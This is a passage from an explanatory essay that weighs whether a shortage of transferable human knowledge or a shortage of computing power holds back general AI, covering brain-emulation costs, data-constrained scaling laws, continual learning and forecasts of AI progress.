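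Next, a machine cuts the tissue into slices. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe cutting about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it at once, because losing several slices in a row would have left a gap in every neuron that passed through them.

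Five electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices. The time depends mainly on the number of pixels. If each pixel covers 4 by 4 nanometres and each slice is 40 nanometres thick, a cubic millimetre contains

10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 4 × 40) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ pixels.

At one byte per pixel, that is 1.6 petabytes, close to the 2 petabytes the team collected. Some microscopes save time by scanning with many beams at once. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues used one with 61 beams to scan a piece of human brain for *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*.

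A neural network traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons that only touch, and people then correct these mistakes on a screen. In the human sample, the 104 neurons they checked needed an average of 504 corrections each for breaks and 257 for false joins. Shapson-Coe and colleagues could set the software to join pieces more readily, which more than halved the breaks but raised the false joins to 400.

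Without proofreading, the map would be badly misleading. In the mouse sample, more than 10,000 pairs of neurons appeared to have four or more synapses between them, but *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that about 97% of these were false joins.

Software also finds the synapses and predicts whether each one excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Electron microscopes show shapes but hardly any chemistry, so researchers have to infer how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires.

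The last step is to run the model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end chip of 2025 could do the arithmetic but had only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would have to be split across several chips. Moving data between them is therefore a bigger problem than computing speed.

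### The largest maps so far

Researchers have mapped whole brains only in small animals. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues published the first map of a whole adult fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), as part of the FlyWire project. Davi Bock's laboratory had taken 21 million images for the map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image them.

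| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Image data | Human correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | 21 million images | about 33 person-years |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2025) | 166,691 | 312 million | 160 trillion volume elements | about 44 person-years |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ (2024) | about 16,000 | about 150 million | 1.4 petabytes | 104 neurons |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million | 2 petabytes | a small fraction of neurons |

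The synapse counts aren't directly comparable. The figure for the female fly includes only synapses between corrected neurons, out of about 130 million that the software found. The other three rows include every synapse the software found.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called the male fly map the largest brain map to date. It is the largest finished map by number of neurons, but the mouse sample has more than ten times its volume. The next whole brain to be mapped will probably be that of a zebrafish larva, which has about 100,000 neurons. Several laboratories have already imaged one and are correcting the tracing.

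Correcting the two fly maps took about half an hour per neuron, assuming 2,000 hours per person-year. This was enough to trace the main branches well. When proofreaders rechecked 826 of FlyWire's neurons, the existing versions scored 99.2 out of 100 for agreement by volume with the rechecked ones. But many synapses sit on thin twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron yet. In the male fly, only 40.1% of connections have a corrected neuron at both ends.

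Missing twigs matter less for strong connections, because two neurons that share dozens of synapses will still appear connected if half are lost. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore count a connection only if it has at least five synapses. This threshold is sensible for studying how a typical fly brain works, but it could be a poor choice for recovering what one fly has learned if the learning changed a few weak connections.

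### What a mouse brain would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, as Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, so human labour would account for more than 95% of the total.

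Scanning runs into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck again. It removes the need for an expert who can explain herself, but it requires many people who can spot a badly traced neuron. Unlike the expert's knowledge, though, software can increasingly replace their skill. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing programs have reduced important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more, bringing the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging. If this held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall from billions of dollars to between $400 million and $600 million. That is an extrapolation, since the largest mouse sample so far is 0.2% of a brain.

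One of the newer programs, PATHFINDER, learns partly from artificial examples, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language news report. Researchers can also make the tissue easier to trace by getting neurons to produce different combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes. Software can then match two fragments with the same barcode even if it has lost the branch between them. This has worked in small demonstrations.

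Reading the barcodes requires a microscope that can detect proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't. Light microscopes can, but they normally blur details as small as a synapse. Expansion microscopy solves this by enlarging the tissue in a gel that swells with water. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes expanding a piece of mouse cortex from about a million cubic micrometres to 3.5 billion, or roughly 15-fold in each direction. Researchers could then use a light microscope to trace individual neurons through the tissue and see proteins at their synapses.

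Imaging this piece took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one light microscope would need about nine months to image a cubic millimetre, while the electron microscopes used for the mouse sample took 30 microscope-months in total. The light microscope was about three times as fast, though its images were coarser within each slice. Its main advantage for emulation may be the chemical information rather than the speed.

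The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. But a mammal's neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish, so each one takes more work to map.

### Scaling up to a human brain

The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain, which makes a whole brain about 1.4 million times as large. Scaling up the storage gives

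1.4 petabytes × 1.4 million ≈ 2 million petabytes, or 2 zettabytes.

Storing one copy would cost about $60 billion at $30 a terabyte, the price AI Impacts used. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold. That would cut the cost to under $500 million, which is expensive but probably manageable.

Imaging is much further out of reach. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' microscope was faster than some, but the mouse sample gives a clearer record of time. Five microscopes working for half a year is 2.5 microscope-years for about a cubic millimetre, so a human brain would take

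2.5 × 1.4 million = 3.5 million microscope-years.

Scanning a human brain in ten years would require 350,000 microscopes. The Wellcome estimate assumes much faster machines, with 20 microscopes scanning the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain in five years, or 0.2 microscope-years per cubic millimetre. Even at that speed, scanning a human brain in ten years would require 28,000 microscopes.

Correcting the tracing of a whole human brain by hand would be infeasible. If each of the 761 corrections per neuron took one minute, one neuron would take nearly 13 hours and the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 1.1 trillion hours. At the Wellcome estimate's $100 to $300 per neuron, the bill for one brain would be between $9 trillion and $26 trillion. Interviewing the same person would cost about $130,000, according to the reconstruction of Mahoney's estimate.

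These figures show that nobody could do the job with today's methods, but they are a poor forecast of what it will cost. The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold in four decades, and another such fall from $100 would bring the cost of tracing a human brain to about $50 billion. Once researchers had an emulation, they could copy it, as they can a trained model. Fixed tissue also has an advantage over a living brain, because researchers can store the slices for years while they image them.

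The delay limits what a scan could collect. If the delay were ten years, the emulated nurse would know how to assess a patient but not which drugs had come into use since her death.

### Why a wiring diagram isn't yet knowledge

Suppose neuron C receives six synapses from A, which excite it, and four from B, which inhibit it. If all ten synapses are equally strong, the net input to C is 6 − 4 = +2, and C may fire. If B's synapses are twice as strong as A's, the net input is 6 − 8 = −2, and C does not fire. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, so we can't determine from it what C does.

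Confusing excitatory and inhibitory synapses would be worse than misjudging their strength. In the human sample, the software correctly classified 87% of the excitatory synapses and 85% of the inhibitory ones that people checked. Dorkenwald and colleagues improve on such guesses for the fly by combining the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses. They assume that each neuron releases only one of the main signalling chemicals, although some fly neurons are known to release more than one. Their map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons, because the images aren't sharp enough to show them.

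Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread through the brain and change how whole circuits respond. Hungry flies, for example, often choose cooler places than well-fed ones. A model with fixed wiring and no hunger signal would have no mechanism for this shift. Animals use hundreds of neuromodulators, but researchers can measure only a few of them in action. *In Silico*, an article on brain modelling, warns that models based on connectivity may be severely limited without this information, or without data on the properties of the tiny channels that determine how each neuron fires.

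Even perfect information about every synapse at the time of death would not show how synapses change with experience. An emulated nurse without working rules for learning might recognise every patient she had known but be unable to remember one she met this morning. Researchers would have to study living brains to give her those rules.

Researchers hope to learn how to fill in the missing properties by recording a brain's activity before they scan it. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote that it was useless to ask for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues have now come fairly close. They recorded activity from about 76,000 neurons while their mouse watched videos, and later sliced roughly the same piece of its brain. A program trained on paired recordings and scans like these might learn to predict what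 a neuron does from its shape and connections.

Zanichelli and colleagues want to perfect this in worms, flies and young zebrafish, then apply it to mammals. They think physical limits will prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. The plan therefore depends on rules learned in small animals also holding in mammals, and it is far from certain that they will. For instance, some worm neurons mostly use smoothly varying signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes common in mammals.

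### What simulated worms and flies can do

The worm *C. elegans* is the best evidence that a wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had a map of its roughly 300 neurons for 40 years, but they still can't emulate it. BAAIWorm, a detailed simulation from 2024, includes 136 of the neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it reproduces the zigzag path by which a worm moves towards a chemical. But its builders set the strengths of its synapses by adjusting them until the simulated activity resembled recordings of real worms, not by reading them from a scan.

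Despite their simple bodies, two worms of the same age can also differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections. Nobody yet knows whether these differences reflect what the worms have learned, or whether they affect behaviour much.

Fly models have done better at predicting things that researchers didn't build in. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and colleagues used the FlyWire map to simulate the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of a connection, and the predicted signalling chemical determines whether it excites or inhibits. Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired. The model correctly predicted neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and that flies need to start feeding.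 It also identified neurons in the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

This result is impressive for so crude a model, because it shows that wiring alone can predict some behaviour. But feeding and grooming involve fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a muscle. In the model, every neuron has the same basic properties, nothing fires without stimulation, and no synapse changes with experience. A real male fly learns to court less after a female rejects him, but the model has no way to acquire such a memory.

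A simulated brain is easy to overrate when it has a body. If engineers have programmed the body to walk, the brain model only has to start the walking and steer it, and the lifelike leg movements come from the engineers' program. A good test is to damage the simulated wiring and see whether the behaviour goes wrong. When BAAIWorm's builders removed the simulated synapses, this disrupted activity throughout the network and impaired the worm's forward movement. A fair test of emulation would also include situations that the modellers didn't use to build the model.

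### Can anyone read a memory from a scan?

Berg and colleagues' map covers nearly every neuron in one male fly. In principle, it might show whether a female had ever rejected him, but no one is known to have read a learned memory of this kind from a static scan of any animal.

One difficulty is telling learned differences from accidental ones. Much of a fly's wiring is similar from one fly to the next, so researchers can identify a neuron by comparing maps. But the mushroom body, which flies need in order to learn about smells, varies greatly between individuals. Some of its connections looked random in early studies, though later work found some order in them. An unusual connection there could be a memory or an accident of that fly's development. Scanning many trained and untrained flies could separate the two, but with the methods used so far, correcting the map of each fly's brain would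 take 30 or 40 person-years. Scanning only the mushroom body would take much less work.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether memories could be read from a scan of the brain's structure, even in principle. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but respondents didn't agree on which physical details matter or how fine a scan would have to be. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could extract any long-term memory from a static picture of a brain's structure was about 40%. They gave about the same chance that a preserved brain contains enough information to build a working emulation.

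These are opinions about an experiment nobody has done, so the 40% reflects the state of the evidence more than it does the brain itself. Still, it suggests that anyone counting on this route is relying on an assumption many specialists doubt.

With a working emulation, nobody would need to decode memories one by one. People could ask the emulated nurse what she knew, just as they would ask the original. She would still have to put her answers into words, but many copies of her could see patients at once, using her tacit skill even if nobody ever understood how it worked. A fast enough computer could also run her at many times normal speed. Reading a single memory is still a useful early test, because an emulation can't contain a memory that the scan didn't capture.

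### Would another kind of AI come first?

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human brain emulation is likely a few decades away. The median estimate from neuroscientists in the 2025 survey was later, at about 2125. Progress may be slow partly because the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

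Shulman objects that researchers could build general AI from a partial understanding of the brain long before they could copy a particular mind. If they worked out how a cortical column, a small repeating unit of the cortex, processes information, they could use the same method in an artificial network. They might learn this from a few cubic millimetres of tissue, whereas copying a mind requires all 1.4 million cubic millimetres of the brain.

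This is a strong objection to emulation as the first route to general AI, and it is stronger now that language models have been built with little help from brain scans. It is a weaker objection to emulation as a way to transfer knowledge. A machine that learned the way a cortical column does would learn as the nurse does, but it would lack the knowledge she gained from years on the ward. It would still have to get its knowledge from text, recordings or its own experience, though it might need far fewer examples than today's models do.

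Shulman also thinks that advanced AI could develop whole-brain emulation quickly. In that case, emulation would arrive too late to supply the knowledge for the first general AI, but it might still have other uses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong forum memo, examines the hope that emulations, if ready in time, could multiply the amount of trusted human thinking available while people are dealing with the first general AI systems.

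## Whether transfer or computation holds back general AI

Knowledge transfer is the main limit on general AI if more computing power, used with the same human data, would improve AI systems only a little. For pretraining on text, researchers can test this by training larger and larger models on a fixed amount of text.

### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law after the model DeepMind built with it:

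L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the colours and positions of points on one of DeepMind's charts. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

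L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

with the loss in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. Suppose a developer starts with 25 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Computing | Cost of small model | Cost of limited text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 500 billion | 1× | 0.117 | 0.110 | 2.043 |
| 250 billion | 500 billion | 10× | 0.052 | 0.110 | 1.979 |
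| 2.5 trillion | 500 billion | 100× | 0.024 | 0.110 | 1.950 |
| Unlimited | 500 billion | Unlimited | 0 | 0.110 | 1.927 |
| 250 billion | 5 trillion | 100× | 0.052 | 0.047 | 1.917 |

If a developer has only 500 billion tokens of text, the first tenfold increase in computing helps, but the second helps less than half as much. With 5 trillion tokens, 100 times the original computing gives a better result than any amount of computing could with 500 billion.

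DeepMind's original numbers would give a penalty of 0.19 for limited text instead of 0.11, so the correction makes data look less scarce. The correction doesn't change DeepMind's main advice to increase parameters and tokens together, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms.

The law is much less informative about today's largest models. With 100 trillion distinct tokens, roughly the web's usable supply, it predicts that limited text adds only 0.016 to the loss. The training runs used to fit the law had at most 500 billion tokens, and the standard error on E alone is 0.03, so the fit can't show whether more text would still help at that scale.

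Loss is also an average over all tokens, so a model can predict most text very well and still fail to predict which supplier delivers late. The formula has no term for experts' tasks, recordings or trial and error.

### Training on the same text for longer

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes over the same text. Larger models overfitted sooner, meaning that they memorised their training text in ways that made them worse at predicting new text. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the loss:

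P × R × N/U

Here R is the number of extra passes, U the number of distinct tokens and P a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size or halving the text doubles the penalty. In one test with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the optimum was 700 million parameters and ten passes under the Chinchilla law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under a fuller version of the new law. The larger model's loss was about 0.2 bits per token lower.

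Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found another fault in the older formula. In their experiments, a shortage of text hurt performance more as models got larger, whereas the formula implies that it hurts a large model no more than a small one. If their result also holds for much larger models, the fixed-text rows in the table are too optimistic.

Better training methods can make up for some of the missing text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on computing. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which shrinks the parameters throughout training and so makes memorising harder. Larger models now did better, though the trend suggested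 that the loss would not fall below 3.43 nats however large the model. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered this limit. They estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their improvements combined.

A fivefold gain equals less than two years of growth in training sets at the 2.4-fold annual rate that Epoch AI measured. The experiment used 75,000 times less text than Llama 3 was trained on, so it is only weak evidence about the largest models. But it shows that the limit set by a given amount of text depends partly on how a developer trains the model.

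### Where models have improved fastest

Language models have improved most at mathematics and programming, where people have published many worked examples and a program can check the answers. A shortage of computing power alone wouldn't explain why they improved most there, because developers can use it on any subject.

Models have been slower to learn to operate ordinary software than to code, even though a program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Patel argues that tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Developers can copy a coding project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, so developers pay people to build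 imitation websites, which is slow. Patel also mentions that pretraining included less good visual material, and that video quickly fills the context window. The context window is a limit of computing and design, but people have to supply the imitation websites and the visual material.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, goes further and argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, from better filtering of web pages to expert-made examples. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* takes up his point and notes that developers are teaching models skills such as using Excel one at a time. It argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that general AI is not close if they won't.

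The dilemma leaves out a third possibility. AI research is among the skills that developers teach one at a time, and a model that was good at it might find a better way to learn. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a way that narrow progress could become broad, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Is knowledge interchangeable?

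Journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) that computing power can be moved from one problem to another, but knowledge often can't. Knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Rocket companies have the relevant knowledge, so Lee expected them to build the best AI for designing rockets, alone or with a partner.

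He also distinguished a shortage of text from a shortage of knowledge. A physics student who reached the limit of what physicists know after 20 textbooks would learn little from another 180. Lee therefore expected models to level off near human ability on many tasks, even if they learned from text as efficiently as people do. Going further would take slow experiments in the real world, like Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament.

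Lee is right that more computing can't reveal what only a rocket company knows. But one model can learn both literature and rocketry, so a developer that obtains the company's knowledge can add it to everything else the model has learned. Some knowledge can also partly substitute for other knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites research in which good text in one language partly made up for missing text in another.

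Lee's prediction of a plateau has been less accurate for tasks that a program can score. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems in AI research, though the same models often failed at complex debugging. Lee made an exception for chess because a computer can keep searching for better moves, and these optimisation problems are similar.

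### Learning on the job

A new employee learns much of what she needs to know on the job. An AI system that could do the same would gain local knowledge while working, and nobody would have to spend 40 hours explaining each workplace to it. Researchers call this continual learning. For agents, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it as using experience and feedback to update stored memories and skills, the model's parameters, or both.

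Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, and he found it hard to get humanlike work out of the models. He thinks this difficulty, more than stodgy management, explains why large companies haven't used models to transform how they work.

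Updating a model's parameters after each day's work is risky because new learning tends to overwrite old learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the human brain avoids this by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while another, the neocortex, changes slowly. For now, AI models depend on people to collect new data, design the training and rebuild them when they fail in new situations, as Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complain in a 2026 paper described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

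Agents can also keep notes while their parameters stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with the language model Mistral Large on a benchmark where the best models succeed about 25% of the time. Without notes, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Notes from its own experience raised this to 10.3%, and human instruction raised it to about 17%. Of 84 tasks the agent had never solved without notes, it solved 5 after learning from experience and 22 after instruction. However, it later retained 88% of the solutions it had found through experience and only 65% of those from instruction.

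The results support Patel's claim that models learn poorly on the job, and they suggest that human teaching still helps an agent much more than practice does. But Mistral Large was well behind the best models on this benchmark, and a stronger model might learn more from its own attempts.

Optimists think longer context windows could solve the problem without changing any parameters, since a model could reread a record of its first six months at work. Those months might include 1,000 hours of reading and conversation. At 150 words a minute, that is 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens, which is 12 times the capacity of a million-token window. A few more years of progress could produce a window that large, though a record of what an employee saw would take far more space.

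Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That November, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) still called for research on how to make stored experience and parameter updates work together. This is closer to what Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025, that developers would soon release something they called continual learning, but that matching people might take another 5 to 10 years.

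### Do people really learn from less?

If machines could learn from as few examples as people seem to need, a nurse could train one much as she trains a student, and transferring her knowledge would take far less work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Critics of this comparison object that it counts only words. Zheng and Meister estimate that one eye receives more than a billion bits per second. By the age of 20, a person has been awake for about 420 million seconds and received around 4 × 10¹⁷ bits through that eye. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, at four bytes each, come to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the person has received almost 900 times as much data as the model.

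But most of the eye's input is repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, still learned several languages and earned a university degree. Her case suggests people don't need two decades of vision to learn efficiently from words, though she could learn about objects by touching and moving them.

The two sides of this disagreement imply different remedies. If people learn quickly because of what they have already seen and done, developers could use recordings to give machines a similar start, then copy the result. If the brain has a better learning method, researchers have to discover it, and recording more people won't help much. Either remedy would work for every later skill, so the large number of examples needed today is a poor guide to how many will be needed in the future.

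Some optimists accept that models need about a million times as many training examples as people do, but answer that one round of training can serve billions of conversations. Like copying, this helps much less with local knowledge.

### Progress while the supply of text stood still

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the text on the web grows by 3%, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. If the supply of public text had been holding AI back, progress should have slowed sharply in 2025 and 2026.

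The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying computing by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points, so a 16-point gain corresponds to roughly 12 times as much computing. The gain is good evidence that developers hadn't exhausted what they could do with public text. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that transfer holds back general AI, because developers were also buying books, expert answers and training environments.

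Better algorithms are another reason for the progress. The computing needed to match GPT-2's loss fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most such progress lets models learn more from the same data, so data needn't become a bottleneck. Millidge attributes the same kind of progress to better data. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by training with new methods on old data and with old methods on new data, but companies rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to try this at full scale.

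### Power, chips and money

Cunningham and colleagues describe three kinds of bottleneck in AI research: human researchers, computing and data. Research might stall for lack of people if AI agents can write code but can't judge which ideas are worth trying, or for lack of computing because ideas need testing. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. There is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs, so better algorithms may require more chips.

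In a 2024 report, Epoch AI compared several limits on training runs up to 2030. It expected electric power to be the first limit reached, at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, followed by the supply of chips and then data. But its data estimate included images and video. Text alone would run out sooner, since training on the 400 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated would take only 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a quarter of the power limit.

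Local opposition adds to the pressure on power and land. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even so, the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. Companies can want more computing than they can get even while its supply grows much faster than any supply of human knowledge.

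OpenAI's projected research computing for 2026, at $19 billion, is about ten times the cheapest version of Mahoney's estimate, which is $1.9 billion for dictation by one expert in each of 1,000 occupations. It is about one five-hundredth of the $10 trillion for collecting what is unique to each person, and a tiny fraction of the full $1 quadrillion. If dictation supplied everything a general AI lacked, a large developer could already have paid for it. None has built a general AI that way, which suggests that dictation isn't enough or that models can't yet make good use of it.

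A company's spending also shows which inputs it believes matter most. If a company divides its budget optimally, the share it spends on an input equals that input's elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. A developer that spent $1 billion on training environments and $19 billion on computing would be acting as if 1% more computing raised output 19 times as much as 1% more environments. Such a split counts against transfer being the binding constraint. But the rule assumes the developer can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, which may not be true of good expert work.

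### Has AI dented the job market?

Mahoney suggested in December 2025 that AI's lack of noticeable effect on the job market might show how expensive knowledge is to collect. Surveys from 2026 differ on how much AI has affected work. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which would mean about 0.6% less labour. By contrast, technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

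Both surveys rely on people's own judgments, and workers can overestimate how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. The executives' answers could also miss real losses. A firm that hires three fewer graduates may truthfully report no overall effect, even if many firms doing the same would make it much harder for graduates to find work. Mahoney's remark fits the executives' answers, but they don't establish that nobody has lost out.

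*Learning on the Job* offers a small test of whether missing knowledge is the obstacle, because instruction gave the agent some of what it lacked. The agent then succeeded more than twice as often, as Mahoney's explanation would predict, but still failed in about 83% of attempts. Either the instruction left out a lot or the agent had other weaknesses.

### What forecasts assume

Many formal forecasts of AI progress focus on computing power and algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, an early example, uses a "compute-centric framework". Cunningham and colleagues include data in their fuller models, and allow for a loop in which AI makes the economy grow and the larger economy generates more data.

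The paper leaves data out when it puts numbers into the model. It assumes that capabilities depend only on computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and notes that there are hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data. On these assumptions, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the capabilities index made AI research at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the recent gain per point is 9%. If a shortage of data halved what better algorithms add to capabilities, the 15% threshold would rise to 31%.

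The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how far dates could move. If computing grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, the index rises by 6.5 × (ln 4 + ln 3), or about 16 points a year. Suppose general AI is 32 points above today's best models, a distance chosen only for illustration.

| Assumption | Points a year | Years to gain 32 points |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and algorithms both keep improving | 16 | 2.0 |
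| Algorithmic gains stop for lack of new data | 9 | 3.6 |
| They stop, and computing also helps half as much | 4.5 | 7.1 |

In these cases a shortage of data delays general AI by two to five years. The delay would be much longer if a necessary skill depended on knowledge that no channel could supply, because points gained on other skills wouldn't make up for the missing one.

Some of the disagreement over dates comes from forecasting different things. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel forecasts that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as people do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that most jobs require, and they think the narrow ones are more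 likely to accelerate rapidly in the near term. Clark and Patel could both be right, because a company can test much of its AI research on its own computers, while learning a job requires finding out things that only the people at that workplace know.
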